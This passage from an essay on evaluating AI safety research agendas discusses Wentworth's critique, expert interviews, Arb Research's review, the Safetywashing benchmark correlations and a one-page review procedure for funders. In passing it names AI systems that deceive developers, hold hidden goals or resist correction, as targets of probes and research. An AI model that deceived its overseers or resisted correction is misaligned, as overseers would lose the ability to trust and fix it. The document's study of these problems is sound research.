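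Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but objected that in alignment the most popular work was poor too. The commenter replied that the same had long been true of AI. Wentworth then conceded that interpretability, although most of it was bad, was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected. His complaint about interpretability, one of the most popular areas of alignment, is therefore mainly that there is too little time.

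Two readers who reviewed the post about a year later also disagreed. One thought that much of what Wentworth criticised was researchers sensibly prioritising problems they could make progress on, and that he was mostly complaining about their taste. The other found the flinching model insightful but disliked the assumption that everyone must confront the problem directly. They thought people with good taste can do great work by following their curiosity.

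These replies give strong reasons to doubt that nearly the whole field has drifted from the path, but a supervisor needs to know whether a particular team has, and the replies are much weaker evidence about that.

### What researchers say about their paths

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say what it had done, eight talked about technical solutions, seven about regulation, six about spreading concern for safety among AI developers, and four about basic science. The experts were also asked which research direction would reduce the risk most, and what its theory of change was. The most popular choice was reverse-engineering interpretability, with six in favour and two against.

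The interviewer counted only views that people happened to bring up, so these figures are minimums. Nobody from MIRI was available, which matters because several people criticised MIRI. The interviewees had no consensus about what mistakes the community had made. Some thought it had relied too much on theoretical argument, and others thought it had shown too little independent thought.

A few of the experts disagreed with the whole exercise because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of impact. When the interviewer asked Richard Ngo for a theory of change for basic science, he replied, "I can make up answers to this, but I mostly try not to". His reason was the same one he gave when he used the example of electricity to defend interpretability.

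If a funder demands a theory of change from every researcher, some will make one up, and the made-up ones may read the most smoothly. Funders would do better to let a researcher like Ngo declare a project exploratory and agree on a time limit.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series, collects paths across the field. For most research agendas, it gives a theory of change, the main criticisms and a rough number of full-time staff. The reviewers say they specialize in almost none of these areas and spent about two hours on each entry, so a weak theory of change in the review may be their fault rather than the researchers'.

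The entries vary a lot. The one on debate calls its aims "necessary but probably not sufficient" for safe AI, which at least makes clear that more would be needed. The one on tests for biological and chemical weapons ends with "timely intervention" but does not say who would intervene. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), a page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website, says that such work should quickly produce tools with "immediate, measurable impact" on problems such as detecting hidden goals. This is a reasonable aim for present models, but the path would have to continue to models whose work people cannot check.

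The largest group of researchers works on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model by training it on judgements of its output. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people do this. Its theory of change also has the longest list of assumptions, including that it is hard for a model to deceive people without practice, that models learn roughly human concepts, and that training for what people want also removes what they don't want.

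Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sorts research agendas by the problem they address. It lists 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only 6 for the tendency of capable systems to resist correction. Arb Research's staff estimates for five of those six add up to between 13 and 45 people, and may count some people twice.

Wentworth's selection model would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary commerce, because customers want a model that does as they ask and companies pay for iterative alignment to provide it. The review also has a streetlight problem of its own, since by its compilers' admission it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". A funder looking for neglected problems may therefore not find the most neglected ones there.

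### When a safety score measures something else

A team can also drift while its numbers improve. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure safety or just how capable a model is. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects like mathematics and general knowledge, into a table *B*, and put every column on the same scale. They then found the weighted combination of columns that captured the most variation between models, known as the first principal component, or PC₁. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. Each model *i* received

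capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are the same, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. On average, two capability benchmarks had a correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability that strongly measures it about as well as a capability benchmark does. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40 percent low.

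| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts (used in research on overseeing stronger systems) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
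| GCG | It resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. On the last three in the table, more capable models tended to do worse.

Two measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, show how easily this can happen. One of them, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy on a test of general knowledge. The other, a direct measure of calibration error, had only 20.1 percent. The Brier score is the sum of two averages,

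average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*),

where *c* is the model's stated confidence and *a* the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Lower is better. A model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time scores 0 + 0.24. One that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time scores 0 + 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second looks much better because it knows more.

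Ren and colleagues describe three ways capability work gets treated as safety work. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their work in terms that grantmakers like.

A high correlation means that larger models will probably improve on a property anyway, so a planner should raise the *others do it anyway* figure in the formula for relevance. The property can still be important. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is connected to any end state. A method might also improve one model's score on a correlated benchmark without making the model more capable. Researchers could check for this by keeping the model fixed, though Ren and colleagues say people tend to abandon such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

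The correlations come from older models, and some have probably changed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are now also more aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. This improvement doesn't by itself show whether safety research caused it.

Ren and colleagues blame alignment theory for much of the confusion and want to replace it with measurement, while Wentworth wants more people who are strong in theory. The finding by Ren and colleagues is a good reason for a review to measure every step that can be measured. The lie-detector team could run last year's probe, unchanged in design, on this year's model. If accuracy rises by three points, the team should not count that gain as its own progress.

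### A review that fits on a page

A supervisor or funder can use the following procedure every six months:

1. *The researchers write their path on one page and date it.* They keep the earlier versions.
2. *A critic who does not share the agenda reads the page and some of the actual work.* The critic first restates the path until the researchers agree that it is right, and only then objects.
3. *The researchers and the critic each name the weakest step, separately.* They then compare answers, and work out how much of the past six months went on that step.
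4. *The researchers name a result that would end the project.* They do this before running the experiment.
5. *Everyone agrees on a date to look again,* and on who will decide.

The critic has to read the work because a general objection rarely changes anyone's plans. One commenter on Wentworth's post, who shared his worries, complained that critics repeat the same high-level point without engaging with the papers. In the commenter's experience, researchers were often willing to discuss how their work might fail, and even to change direction, when someone had read it and talked to them about it.

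The result that would end the project needs some arithmetic. When an experiment gives a result,

odds afterwards = odds before × P(result if the step holds) / P(result if it fails).

The lie-detector team gave its carry-over step a 5 percent chance of holding. Suppose the team thinks the detector has a 70 percent chance of scoring above 80 percent accuracy on research mathematics if the step holds, and a 10 percent chance if it fails. A pass would raise the team's estimate for the step from 5 percent to about 27 percent, and a miss would lower it to just under 2 percent, so the experiment is useful. If the team could explain a pass and a miss equally well, the two probabilities would be the same and neither result would change its estimate.

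The team's page might then read:

- *Path:* a probe that works on statements nobody can check → developers learn whether a system deceives them → they repair it, using a method from another team → they make a sound safety case before running it.
- *Weakest step:* the probe carries over from easy statements to hard ones.
- *Time spent on it since the last review:* one person in four.
- *Result that would end the project:* accuracy below 80 percent on research mathematics with three different probe designs.
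- *Next review:* 1 April, or earlier if another team publishes the result.

The third line would probably start the most useful conversation.

The funder also has to make it safe for the team to stop. If the team loses its salaries when accuracy falls below 80 percent, it will find a reason to try a fourth design. The funder could promise in advance to pay the team for three months while it writes up the failure and plans something else. The same promise would help Alice. She understood better than most people why her problem was hard, and a clear account of that could save the next person several months. But in Wentworth's story, her funders see only that she has no results.

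### Signs of a rationalised path

- *The story fits any result.* If the probe works on hard statements, the method is promising, and if it doesn't, the team has shown how important the problem is.
- *The end state changes and the work doesn't.* Last year's page was about aligning superintelligence, this year's is about a safe handover to AI researchers, and the experiments are the same. The dated versions make this easy to see.
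- *The path would justify almost anything.* The page reads just as well when a critic swaps in the name of a project that the researchers consider useless.
- *Objections produce new benefits.* The critic says that the probe won't carry over, and hears that the project trains students. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection.
- *The weakest step always belongs to somebody else.* Sometimes it really does. The researchers should then be able to name who is working on it.
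- *The detail is in the wrong place.* The page has six steps for work the team has already finished and one for everything between next year and superintelligence.

None of these proves dishonesty, and a good project can find its path to a solution late, as Ethan Perez's often do. When a supervisor sees two or three of them, she can ask the team to predict the result of its next experiment in writing and to say what it would do differently if the prediction turned out wrong.
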